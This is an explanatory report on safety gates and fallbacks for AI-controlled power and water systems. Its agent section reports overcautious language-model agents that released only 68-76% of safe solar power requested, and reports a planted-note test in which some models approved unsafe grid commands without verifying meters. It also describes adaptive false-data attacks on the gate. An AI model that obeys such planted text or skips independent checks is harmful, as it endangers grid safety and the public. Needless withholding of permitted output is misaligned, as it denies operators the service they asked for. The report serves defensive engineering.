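Xia tested the gates on a simulated feeder, the part of a grid that carries power from a substation to customers. The feeder had 123 buses and 26 solar systems. One simulation held the true state of the grid, which the gates couldn't access. A separate twin, built from the operator's records, supplied the estimates and predictions. The test included 1,654 requests to release more solar power, all of which would bring the voltage close to the limit. The ordinary gate used a full AC calculation and bad-data tests. The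 independent gate used these as well as four meter readings and a trial.

The table shows how many unsafe requests each gate approved. Every gate with added checks also had to pass the ordinary one.

| What was wrong | Unsafe requests tested | Ordinary gate | Meter check added | Trial added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified solar data | 147 | 95% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Wrong phase label | 98 | 42% | 28% | 21% | 12% |
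| Wrong line data | 95 | 24% | 12% | 23% | 10% |
| Wrong inverter setting | 73 | 12% | 3% | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong transformer tap position | 78 | 14% | 1% | 14% | 1% |

Under falsified data, the full independent gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, none of which would have taken the voltage above 1.055. The trial added almost nothing here, because the equipment responded much as the twin predicted. The trial helped most with phase labels, where a meter reading alone was less useful, partly because the label that assigns a meter to a phase comes from the same records.

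The main drawback was that the independent gate refused 22% of safe requests when nothing was wrong with the data, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. All the safe requests were within 1% of the limit, which is a harsher test than normal operation. The meter check alone refused 56% of those within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those at least 0.75% away. Xia therefore suggests reserving the independent check for requests that the twin predicts will end near the limit. This would require fewer readings, but a false estimate can make an unsafe request appear far from the limit, so the utility should choose the cut-off cautiously.

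A simple safety margin gave a much worse trade-off. The ordinary gate, set 0.5% below the limit, refused 51% of safe requests and still approved 71% of unsafe ones under attack. With a 1% margin, it refused every safe request and approved 22% of the unsafe ones.

### Attacks adapted to the gate

The 3.1% result comes from an attack aimed at the ordinary gate. Xia then simulated an attacker who knew each gate's rules and tailored false data to them. Under this attack, the independent gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Its voltage readings were independent, but its predicted voltage rise still relied partly on data from the solar equipment.

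Xia corrected this by calculating the rise from the caps set by the operator, which the attacker couldn't alter. On 143 unsafe requests from a new set of cases, the corrected gate approved 20% when the attack targeted it. A gate that used the same meter readings in its estimate approved 78%. Most of the corrected gate's failures were small, since it approved only 1.7% of the requests that would have taken the voltage above 1.055.

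For a utility that expects a well-informed attacker, 20% is a more realistic planning figure than 3.1%. Even the 20% figure covers only the attacks Xia searched, and it comes from one simulated feeder in a steady state, without communication delays. The wider finding is that every input to the safety calculation, including the gate's own predictions, needs a check on where it came from.

### Agents with access to the meters

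Xia expected language-model agents to repeat the ordinary gate's mistakes, because they worked from the same estimate and twin. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, could also choose to read the independent meters and run a trial. They read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs without a gate. Across 174 unsafe requests under falsified data, none of their decisions broke the voltage limit. A simple script that relied on the estimate broke it every time.

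This is a good reason to give agents access to independent data, but they didn't always use it well. When the request included a planted note that verification wasn't needed, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, but none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. The agents were also cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar power requested in safe cases. The script released 96% when the independent gate checked its requests.

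In another test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as an optional tool, then required its approval. The table includes a script that never used the gate.

| Proposer | Unsafe requests that broke the limit, gate offered | Gate required | Safe solar power released, gate offered | Gate required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 | 77% | 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 | 81% | 79% |
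| Script that never used the gate | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 | 97% | 0% |

Haiku used the gate in 93% of runs when it was optional and Sonnet used it in all of them, so requiring it could change little. The small increases in violations could be due to chance. Almost all the violations came from commands that the gate had wrongly approved. Most of these commands had wrong phase labels and were approved after a trial of only a quarter of the change. The script's results show why a utility should still require the gate. The utility can't know in advance that every model, or every update to a model, will use the gate when it is optional.

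### What counts as separate

A source can be independent of one fault but not another. A second reading from the solar equipment was nearly useless against an attacker who controlled the equipment's data. When the only problem was a wrong phase label, the solar readings were accurate and worked almost as well as those from the smart meters. A water utility would have similar choices when picking a second source for the pressure in a main.

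| Second source | What it may share with the first |
|---|---|
| Another AI model | The sensor reading, and much of its training data |
| A repeat reading | The sensor, its data link and its supplier's software |
| Another sensor in the same cabinet | The power supply, the data link and the technician who calibrates both |
| A battery-powered gauge at the hospital, on another network | The map that shows which main supplies the hospital |

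Another AI model is the weakest of these checks because it adds no measurement. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one benchmark and 42% on another. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors.

Separately written software helps more, although the programs can still fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average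 number of failures from 387 to 131. A utility could use this method to catch bugs in its gate, but not a faulty sensor.

Communication channels need the same scrutiny. In December 2025, an attack cut communication between grid operators and at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, though the farms kept generating power, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that the grid operator's private connection to one site used a router also linked to the compromised plant network. The connection met the operator's requirements, but these didn't cover how staff managed the router.

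Utilities with smart meters already own many of the instruments that Xia's gate needs, but they still have to pay for a protected channel, calibration and accurate records. Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, which is fast enough for decisions about solar caps but not for responding to the loss of a power station, when the grid has 8 seconds. People can do some checks themselves, and CISA and its partners advise training staff to validate AI output with other sensors and their own senses.

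Independent equipment also needs regular upkeep, as two accidents in December 2005 showed. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the UK regulators for major accident hazards, explains that the gauge's three alarms all relied on the stuck reading. The tank also had an independent switch to stop the filling, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position. The supplier hadn't explained this, and the installers left the padlock off because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the resulting explosion injured over 40 people.

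The other accident was at Taum Sauk, a hilltop reservoir in Missouri that stored water for generating electricity. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) found that the pipe holding the level sensors had moved and lifted the sensors, so they read too low. Two backup probes were meant to stop the pumps, but they sat roughly 12 and 20 centimetres above the lowest point of the wall, and both had to be wet for a minute before they would act. Water ran over the wall, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

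A separate pressure gauge in the power station had shown the error the day before, reading 1.3 metres higher than the level sensors and above the level at which the last pump should have stopped. The gauge was less precise and gave a reliable level only when the water was still, but its readings had closely matched the sensors' the previous winter. Comparing the two daily after pumping, with an alarm for any difference over 30 centimetres, would probably have caught the fault in time.

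## What happens when the gate refuses or fails

Independent measurements help a gate refuse harmful commands, but every refusal leaves the plant without a change that the AI commanded. When Xia's gate wrongly refuses to lift a solar cap, the grid loses some cheap power, while at a pumping station a refusal can let a tank drain.

Suppose one pump runs overnight at 50 litres a second, or 180 m³ an hour, and the town's demand rises to 300 m³ an hour at 06:00. The AI asks for a much higher pump speed, and the gate refuses because the step is too large. If the pump stays at its night speed, a tank with 150 m³ above its low limit lasts

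t_hold = 150 m³ ÷ (300 − 180) m³/h = 1.25 hours = 75 minutes

The AI may solve the problem by requesting a smaller step, but a utility can't count on that, so engineers have to decide in advance what the plant does after a refusal.

### Four responses to a refusal

| Response | Works when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | A local loop still corrects for changes, or conditions are steady | Demand rises while a pump stays at a fixed speed |
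| Return to a known setting | The setting suits present conditions | A crew has lowered the pressure to repair a main |
| Hand over to conventional automation | Staff maintain the old controller and it has its own sensors | Engineers tuned it before the town added a new district |
| Call an operator | The process allows time to answer and act | The limit is seconds away, or the gate calls too often |

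Holding the last value is much safer for a setpoint than for a device command. If the gate refuses a new pressure setpoint, the PLC keeps regulating to the old one and speeds up the pumps as demand rises. If the AI controls the pump speed directly, nothing makes that correction. This is a good reason to let an AI write setpoints and leave pump speeds to the local loop.

Returning to a known setting is also a write and can do harm. If an operator has lowered the pressure to 4.2 bar for a repair, an automatic return to 5.0 bar would push water into the open joint. The gate should therefore also check for recent human writes before carrying out its own fallback.

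Calling an operator for every refusal would soon become a nuisance. Most refusals at the Korean drying plant needed no urgent action. The gate could instead call an operator only when t_hold falls below a set time, such as two hours.

A utility can also combine the responses. In the example, the gate could hold the pump speed and immediately call the operator. If the gate has received no acceptable command after 30 minutes, the conventional controller takes over with 45 minutes left. The gate has to keep recalculating the time left, because at a demand of 400 m³ an hour the tank would last only 41 minutes from the start.

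### Blocking or passing commands when the gate fails

The gate can also crash, or lose the twin it uses for predictions. A gate that fails closed then blocks every command, and one that fails open lets every command through.

Failing closed is the better default for a gate that checks commands from an AI. Suppose the gate is down 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year, and the AI sends 50 commands a day, of which 2% are unsafe. A gate that fails open would release about 18 unchecked commands a year, including an unsafe one roughly every three years. The real rate could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the gate and the AI fail independently. A faulty AI could crash the gate with a flood of malformed commands, and an attacker would try to crash it.

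Failing closed is also dangerous if operators' commands go through the same gate, because the failure then locks out the people who would deal with it. Operators need a route around the gate, such as the locked panel for emergency access described earlier. Blocking can also stop a change the plant urgently needs.

Between these extremes, engineers can approve a few actions in advance for use while the gate or its twin is down. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes this as part of a design for AI data centres and the optical networks that connect them, but reports no trial of the design. The design covers four kinds of failure, which have close parallels in a water utility.

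| Failure | Cruzes's response | Possible equivalent for water |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements are missing or old | Use a forecast or a cautious bound, or stop optimising | Assume the lowest tank level that the last reading allows |
| The twin is down | Allow only actions approved in advance | Allow the standby pump to start, but no changes of mode |
| No plan meets every limit | Postpone or move flexible work, keep the rest running and alert the operator | Postpone deliveries to large industrial users, keep supplying the hospital and alert the operator |
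| AI agents lose contact with their coordinator | Freeze at the last settings that worked for all of them | Keep each station at its last agreed setpoint |

While the twin is down, Cruzes would allow only actions that don't increase power use, move computing work or change network routes. Engineers define this "safe envelope" before deployment and review it periodically. The rule wouldn't suit a pumping station, where starting a pump increases power use but may be what the town needs. It may also be too lenient for a data centre, because it would allow slowing a cooling pump, which could overheat the servers.

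A utility would do better to start by listing the writes that its minimum service depends on. Each approved action needs a limit on how often it may run and a condition that the plant can check without the twin, such as a low tank level. The list has to be stored somewhere that still works when the gate fails, preferably in the PLC. Two stations that share a power line should not both have permission to start their largest pumps.

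When no plan meets every limit, Cruzes's design leaves in place any work that can't be delayed or moved, even if this breaks a limit, and alerts the operator. This puts service ahead of the limit, which is reasonable for a limit on carbon emissions but not for one that keeps a pipe from bursting. A utility would have to specify which limits the AI may exceed.

Freezing after a loss of contact prevents one agent from making a change that conflicts with another's. Cruzes acknowledges that the agents then respond less well to changing conditions. Settings that worked together at 03:00 may drain a tank at 07:00, so a freeze needs a time limit too.

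### Acting on old measurements

A gate can work correctly while its measurements are out of date. Cruzes argues that the maximum age of a reading should depend on how fast the quantity changes, not on how often the supplier sends updates. In the design, a reading of the grid's carbon intensity expires after five minutes because a site could cross its emissions limit within a 15-minute gap. A flag on each value shows whether it is a fresh measurement, a forecast or a cautious substitute.

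The substitute for an old reading depends on the quantity. For a slowly changing quantity, such as water consumption, the system can keep the last reading and widen its uncertainty range. For spare power capacity, it can assume a low figure. Some quantities, such as the alarm status of an optical link, have no safe substitute. If that status is missing, the system should stop optimising until it has new data, because assuming the link is healthy could lead it to send traffic over a failing link and cause an outage.

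The same policy works for a town tank. If the last reading, V_last, is *a* hours old, the present volume V lies in the range

V_last − r_out · a ≤ V ≤ V_last + r_in · a

where r_out and r_in are the fastest possible fall and rise. Suppose both are 300 m³ an hour and the last reading was 150 m³ above the low limit. After 20 minutes, the tank could hold anything from 50 to 250 m³ above the limit. After 30 minutes, it could be at the limit. If it overflows at 350 m³, then after 40 minutes it could be too low or about to spill, and the gate can't tell whether to start the pumps or stop them. The gate should call an operator well before then.

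The gate has no such range for a circuit breaker. A breaker that was closed five minutes ago may now be open, so the gate should hold any command that depends on the breaker's position.

An age limit on readings doesn't catch a stuck sensor, like the petrol tank gauge at Buncefield, because the same wrong level can arrive every second with a new timestamp.

### Security software that restarts the plant

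Defensive software can also interrupt a service. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a software agent to respond to intruders in a small industrial network. The agent learned by trial and error from rewards or penalties (reinforcement learning). It could reset one of three control-room computers, one of two water tank processes, or everything at once. A reset reboots the equipment, changes its login details and gives it a new network address.

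The agent couldn't see the intruder directly. Every 30 seconds, it received six counts of network traffic and had to infer how far an attack had progressed. Le and Stadler built a software replica of the network and recorded about 14 days of traffic under attack to train it. They gave each outcome a cost:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has tampered with a tank process | 10 per period |
| Intruder has learned how a computer controls the tanks | 3.5 per period |
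| Agent resets a tank process | 3 |
| Agent resets a control-room computer | 2 |

With these figures, resetting a tank is worthwhile within one period if the chance of tampering is above 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. It can be worthwhile at a lower chance if the tampering would otherwise continue for several periods.

In the replica, the best version of the agent performed almost as well as one that could see the intruder's every step. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent relied on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may behave differently. Le and Stadler also assume that resets take effect immediately, and they acknowledge that the agent doesn't yet consider operational safety.

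Treating every reset as equally harmful is a serious weakness for a real water utility. If a pumping station takes 10 minutes to restart and the town draws 300 m³ an hour, the town uses 50 m³ during the restart. That is a third of a 150 m³ reserve, but all of the reserve if the tank is already down to 50 m³. The same restart could be sensible at midnight and cut off the town at 18:00. An attacker who learned which traffic triggers a reset could also cause outages without reaching a PLC.

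A restart command should therefore go through the gate like any other device command. The gate could require enough water in the tank, allow only one process to restart at a time and limit the number of restarts a day. Resetting a control-room computer is less risky because the PLCs keep running. In Le and Stadler's network, each of the three computers can control both tanks, so operators would still have two while one resets. A utility could let the agent reset these computers automatically but have it ask an operator before restarting a process.

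### What rollback can restore

If a bad command gets through, the obvious remedy is to undo it. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) tested a procedure for undoing AI-recommended changes to security policies. After each change, the procedure checks that every firewall system has reached the intended state. If one hasn't, it restores the last known good state, with a 60-second limit.

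They ran 36 scripted scenarios with this procedure and with a script that imitated human operators. Both used simulated connections to two firewall products. They timed the rollback in only four scenarios. The new procedure finished in time in three of them, and the operator script in one. In the fourth, the researchers had deliberately slowed a connection, and the rollback took about 121 seconds with the new procedure and 144 with the script. A better procedure can't make a slow device respond, and both rollbacks would finish too late for a grid that reaches its frequency limit in 8 seconds.

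The operator script also left the two firewall systems in different states in two of the 36 scenarios, while the new procedure never did. In a waterworks, the equivalent could be a pump that runs against a closed valve. But the new procedure had one fault that the operator script didn't. The new procedure correctly refused a request from someone who hadn't logged in, but kept no record of the attempt, so investigators would have had no sign of a possible break-in.

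These results support checking every device after a change, but four timed cases are too few to show how reliable the rollback is. Agbedo and Qu also gave the new procedure a higher overall score for control, 0.97 compared with 0.72, but they used partly different scoring rules for the two procedures, so the size of the gap means little.

Firewall rules are well suited to rollback because they are only stored information. If the system has a copy of the old rules, it can restore them completely. A setpoint in a PLC is stored information too, but the plant has been responding to it in the meantime. The volume in a tank is

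V(t) = V₀ + ∫ (q_in − q_out) dt

where V₀ is the volume at the start and q_in and q_out are the flows in and out. Rollback corrects the flows from now on, but not what the integral has already added up. If a bad command stops the pumps for 15 minutes while the town draws 300 m³ an hour, the tank loses 75 m³. Restoring the command may take a second, but with both pumps running the tank gains only 60 m³ an hour, so it needs another 75 minutes to recover.

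| Bad command | What rollback restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pumps for 15 minutes | The run command | 75 m³ of missing water |
| Overfill the tank | The valve setting | Spilled water and any flood damage |
| Double the chlorine dose | The dosing setpoint | Overdosed water already in the mains |
| Disconnect a generator | Permission to reconnect | A restart that can take hours |

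A disconnected generator can rejoin the grid only after its voltage, frequency and phase match the grid's. A large steam plant that has cooled down may need many hours to restart. In the meantime, either other generators replace its power or relays disconnect customers.

A gate should therefore check how long the plant would take to recover from a command, as well as whether the setting is reversible. If recovery takes longer than the reserve lasts, a rollback plan cannot replace checking the command properly in advance.

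The rollback also needs checking. Suppose the AI switches the supply from pump A to pump B, and pump A then breaks down. Restoring the previous state would stop the only working pump. The gate should treat a rollback as a new command and test it against the plant's current state.

### Running the plant by hand

If the AI, the gate and the conventional automation are all unavailable, people have to run the plant. A SANS Institute survey found that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain this beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, repeated the figure a week after the survey was published, and The IT Nerd also reported it.

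*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a SANS survey of 696 people who work in industrial security. SANS asked them whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without a central control system. Of the respondents, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know, so the result doesn't mean that 85% would fail. Excluding those who didn't know, about a quarter said they were fully capable. The 40% who didn't know are a concern in themselves, because they can't safely plan around manual operation.

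The survey covered many industries, and Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven security vendors sponsored it. Results were more favourable in an earlier SANS survey of water utilities. Parsons (2025), in *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management*, reports that 61% had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked. That figure has no minimum duration, so it could include a utility that ran by hand for only one afternoon. The two surveys don't show that manual operation has become harder.

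Two days is a demanding test mainly because of staffing. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations that each need someone on site around the clock. Covering them in 12-hour shifts takes 24 people. If only 10 of its staff know the equipment, it can run five stations. Many utilities may have less cover than their staff numbers suggest. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

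Those people also have to remember how to do the job. Some of the best evidence on this comes from aviation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If control-room staff are similar, they may still know how to open a valve but be slow to work out which one.

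AI may weaken skills fairly quickly. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Doctors and pilots do very different work from grid or water operators, but all of them have to take over when automation is unavailable.

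Drills are the obvious remedy, but the evidence for them is limited. In the SANS survey, 29% of organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% had never formally tested them. Among those that tested every year and included control systems in their continuity plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are estimates rather than measured recovery times, and organisations that hold drills may also have more money and staff. Hinton cites a finding by the data-security company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

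Exercises often don't require the people who would run the plant to attend. In a smaller SANS survey of security leaders, 83% said their exercises required the office IT security team, but only 58% said they required plant managers and frontline operators. Zorz reports that every leader who answered expected production to continue if the office IT systems were fully compromised. Losing the control system would be harder to handle, so the leaders and practitioners don't necessarily disagree.

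A useful drill would have the night crew run real stations without the AI or the central screens. It should include a false sensor reading, since Casner's pilots had particular trouble recognising failed instruments. It should also last through at least one shift change, so the utility can find out whether the second crew knows as much as the first.

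## How failures spread between power, water and transport

A crew that can run a pumping station by hand still needs electricity for the pumps. The power station that supplies that electricity may need river water for cooling, and the railway that delivers its fuel needs electricity and telecommunications for signals. A fault in another sector can therefore interrupt a utility's service even if the utility has prepared well for the loss of its own AI.

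### Four kinds of dependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted these links into four kinds.

| Kind | What links the systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs a material output of the other | Pumps need electricity; power stations need cooling water |
| Cyber | One needs data from the other | Rail signals need a telecommunications link to the control centre |
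| Geographic | One local event can damage both | A water main and a power cable cross the same bridge |
| Logical | Anything else, often people, money or rules | Two utilities rely on the same repair contractor |

Organisational links, such as the shared contractor, are logical links. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) notes that most analyses focus on physical and cyber links, although logical ones matter too.

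Rinaldi and colleagues cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite, which stopped most pagers in the US from working, including those of many doctors. They also cite California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, when electricity shortages disrupted fuel pipelines and the pumps that moved irrigation water.

Common-cause failures differ from cascading and escalating failures. In a cascading failure, one system brings down another, as when a power cut stops water pumps. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one system worsens or prolongs a separate failure in another, as when a telephone outage delays the repair of a power line brought down by a storm. These failures need different remedies. A backup generator helps protect a water utility against a cascading failure from the grid, but not against a common cause such as a flood that submerges both the substation and the generator.

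### Buffers and deadlines

A buffer is a store, such as a battery, a fuel tank or a reservoir, that lets a service continue for a while without its usual supply. When that supply fails, the time left to restore it before the service stops is the amount stored divided by the rate of use.

Most services rely on several buffers at once. Suppose a pumping station has a generator with fuel for 24 hours and sends its readings through a mobile phone mast with a 4-hour battery. In a 12-hour power cut, the pumps can run throughout, but the control room stops receiving readings after 4 hours. The town still has water if a local controller holds the pressure. But if the station needs a setpoint from an AI in a distant data centre every 15 minutes, the fuel is of little use after the fourth hour.

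Fuel deliveries can also fail. A supplier can promise the same lorry to a hospital, a water utility and a telephone company because they rarely all need it on the same day, but in a regional blackout they do. The water utility should plan on having only the fuel it has on site, unless it has checked who else is relying on the delivery.

### The inoperability input-output model

To estimate how much a failure in one sector costs the others, analysts can use a model that Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang published in 2001. They adapted it from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries buy from each other. It has the form

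q = Aq + c

where q lists each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it has lost, and c lists the losses from the original event. Each entry in the matrix A is the share of its output that one sector would lose if another failed completely.

Suppose a storm directly disables 30% of the power supply. Water depends on power with a weight of 0.4, rail on power with 0.8, and power on water with 0.1. The equations are

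q_power = 0.3 + 0.1 · q_water

q_water = 0.4 · q_power

q_rail = 0.8 · q_power

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q_power = 0.3 + 0.04 · q_power, so q_power = 0.3 ÷ 0.96 = 0.3125. Power therefore loses about 31%, water 12.5% and rail 25%. Applying the equations repeatedly gives the same answer and shows where the extra loss comes from.

| Step | Power | Water | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
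| Direct damage | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Power loss reaches water and rail | 30% | 12% | 24% |
| Water loss reaches power | 31.2% | 12% | 24% |
| Extra power loss reaches water and rail | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Final result | 31.25% | 12.5% | 25% |

The loop between power and water adds little to the losses because the product of its two weights is only 0.04. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.5, their product would be 0.45, and the power sector would lose 0.3 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%, of its output in the same storm. A utility that wants to limit a cascade should therefore look first for loops with high weights in both directions.

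The model leaves out time, thresholds and repair. It gives only a final state, so the result is the same for a water utility with a full reservoir as for one with an empty tank. Losses in the model are also proportional, although real equipment often works fully or not at all. For example, a signalling centre with 70% of the power it needs doesn't run 70% of its trains. The equation also has no term for restoring the power line.

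A later, dynamic version of the model adds a speed of adjustment *k* for each sector. If water has a *k* of 0.25 per hour and the power loss stays constant, after two hours the water sector has lost about 5% of its normal output, which is 39% of its final loss. This still doesn't describe a tank well, because a town with two hours of water in its tank loses no supply for two hours and then loses a great deal at once.

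The weights are also a problem because analysts often derive them from economic statistics on what each sector buys from the others. Spending can understate dependence. A water utility may spend a tenth of its budget on electricity, but most of its pumps stop without power. The model is suitable for roughly ranking which sectors to protect, but an operator can't use it to estimate how long the hospital will have water.

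### Network models and the dispute about them

Network models can produce the sudden collapses that a proportional model misses. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published the best-known one in *Nature* in 2010, using Italy's 2003 blackout as their motivating example. In that blackout, lost power stations disabled communication nodes, which in turn disrupted the grid.

They modelled two networks, such as a power grid and its communications, in which each node depends on one node in the other network. Some nodes fail at random. Any node that loses its connection to the main group in its own network then fails too, and takes its partner with it. The process repeats until nothing more fails. For networks with random links, the share of nodes still working at the end, P, satisfies

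P = p · (1 − e^(−kP))²

where *p* is the share that survived the initial failure and *k* the average number of links per node. The square is there because a node has to stay connected in both networks. For a single network, the same equation applies without the square. With four links per node, the results are as follows.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
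|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 76% | 0% | 0% |

Between 35% and 39%, the working share of the paired networks falls from nearly half to zero, while the single network declines gradually. If real infrastructure behaved like this, operators would have little warning before a total collapse.

Researchers disagree about whether models based only on a power grid's connections can show how failures spread. When a line trips, the power it carried may overload another line hundreds of kilometres away, so failures don't necessarily pass between neighbouring nodes. In 2010, Paul Hines and colleagues compared these models with a model of power flow and found that the simpler ones could mislead planners about where a grid is vulnerable.

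In 2017, Mert Korkali, Hines and others simulated power grids coupled to communication networks. In all but their most extreme case, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because the communication network let operators respond during a cascade. The original model leaves out such benefits and includes only the harm from a link.

Even in the original kind of model, backups make a large difference. In a 2010 follow-up, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the abrupt collapse becomes a gradual decline. A battery or a local controller reduces this dependence, at least until the battery runs out. The case for fallbacks therefore holds whichever side of the dispute is right, though the 39% figure shouldn't guide the design of a real grid.

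### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the rise in voltage described earlier brought down the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal, and more than 50 million people lost power. The ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) does not list AI among the causes.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. A generator can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. A plant might absorb 20 units while producing 100 MW. If it cut its output to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10, even if the voltage was already too high. Each plant that reduced its output or disconnected therefore raised the voltage for the others.

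Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's 472-page report, gives the sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | The grid oscillates twice; operators damp the oscillations, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs further while large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
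| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Operators had about 20 seconds to act after the first of these trips. Staff had to switch some equipment by hand, including shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there wasn't time to connect the rest.

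Some generators disconnected earlier than the rules allowed because their owners had set the overvoltage protection too low. A gate that checks only new commands would not find such settings. Utilities also need to audit their existing settings, as the panel recommends.

The automatic defence plans worked as designed but still failed, because the grid was not prepared to lose generation through high voltage. Cutting off customers when the frequency falls makes up for lost generation, but it doesn't lower a voltage that is too high. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

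*De la dependència a la resiliència* (Farnós, Pinós and colleagues, 2025), a report by Catalan industrial engineers, credits the protection systems that disconnected the lines to France and Morocco with keeping the collapse out of North Africa and the rest of Europe. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, however, cutting a link can never help.

### Which services followed, and when

Services without a buffer stopped immediately. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that all trains and metros stopped, traffic lights went out and payment systems halted. In Portugal the blackout stopped 93 trains, according to Review Energy's *Portugal’s critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*. The number would have been higher without a rail strike that day. The tracks and other infrastructure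 were undamaged.

Mobile networks lasted longer, but in some places only slightly. TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* cites measurements by the company Ookla, which found that smaller sites in Spain began to fail within 30 minutes. At the worst point, more than half of users in some regions had no signal.

Portuguese base stations have batteries that last two to eight hours, and the most critical ones also have generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Batteries that took over at 12:33 would have run out between about 14:30 and 20:30, but Portugal's grid was not fully restored until 00:22 the next day.

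One operator in Portugal had at least six hours of backup at most of its sites, and its core network never failed. But its representative said in Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* that refuelling the generators was a bottleneck, and the company had to ask the civil protection authorities for help. Roaming traffic also tripled that day, adding to the network's load as its sites ran short of power.

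Vodafone Spain also kept its control centres and data centres running, according to TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*. The weak point was the last few kilometres of the network to the user. An AI in a well-protected data centre can therefore keep working while a water utility's pumping station cannot reach it. The station might have lost its AI, alarms and remote approvals within half an hour.

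The effects on other services depended on their backups and on what else they needed:

- **Emergency calls.** Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that the telecoms regulator found access to the 112 number severely restricted on fixed lines. Calls still went through where at least one mobile network was working.
- **Water and hospitals.** In Catalonia both largely kept working. Farnós and colleagues still advise water utilities to check how long their backup systems would last in a longer outage.
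- **Air travel.** Portuguese air traffic control stayed fully operational, but Lisbon airport cancelled 348 flights, which affected 66,000 passengers. In Spain, problems with ground transport contributed to many cancellations.
- **Ports.** Ships had their own power, but the equipment on land could not move containers.

For a complete power failure, the weights in the worked example would have predicted an 80% loss of rail service and a 40% loss of water service. In the actual outage, trains stopped entirely because the loss of power crossed a threshold, while Catalonia's water supply mostly held because it had buffers.

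Restoration was slow because most power stations need outside electricity to start. A few can start using their own batteries or generators, which is called a black start, and then supply others. Several attempts to rebuild the grid this way failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 04:00 the next morning, and the Spanish government committee's investigation followed the restoration of supply until 14:36 that day.

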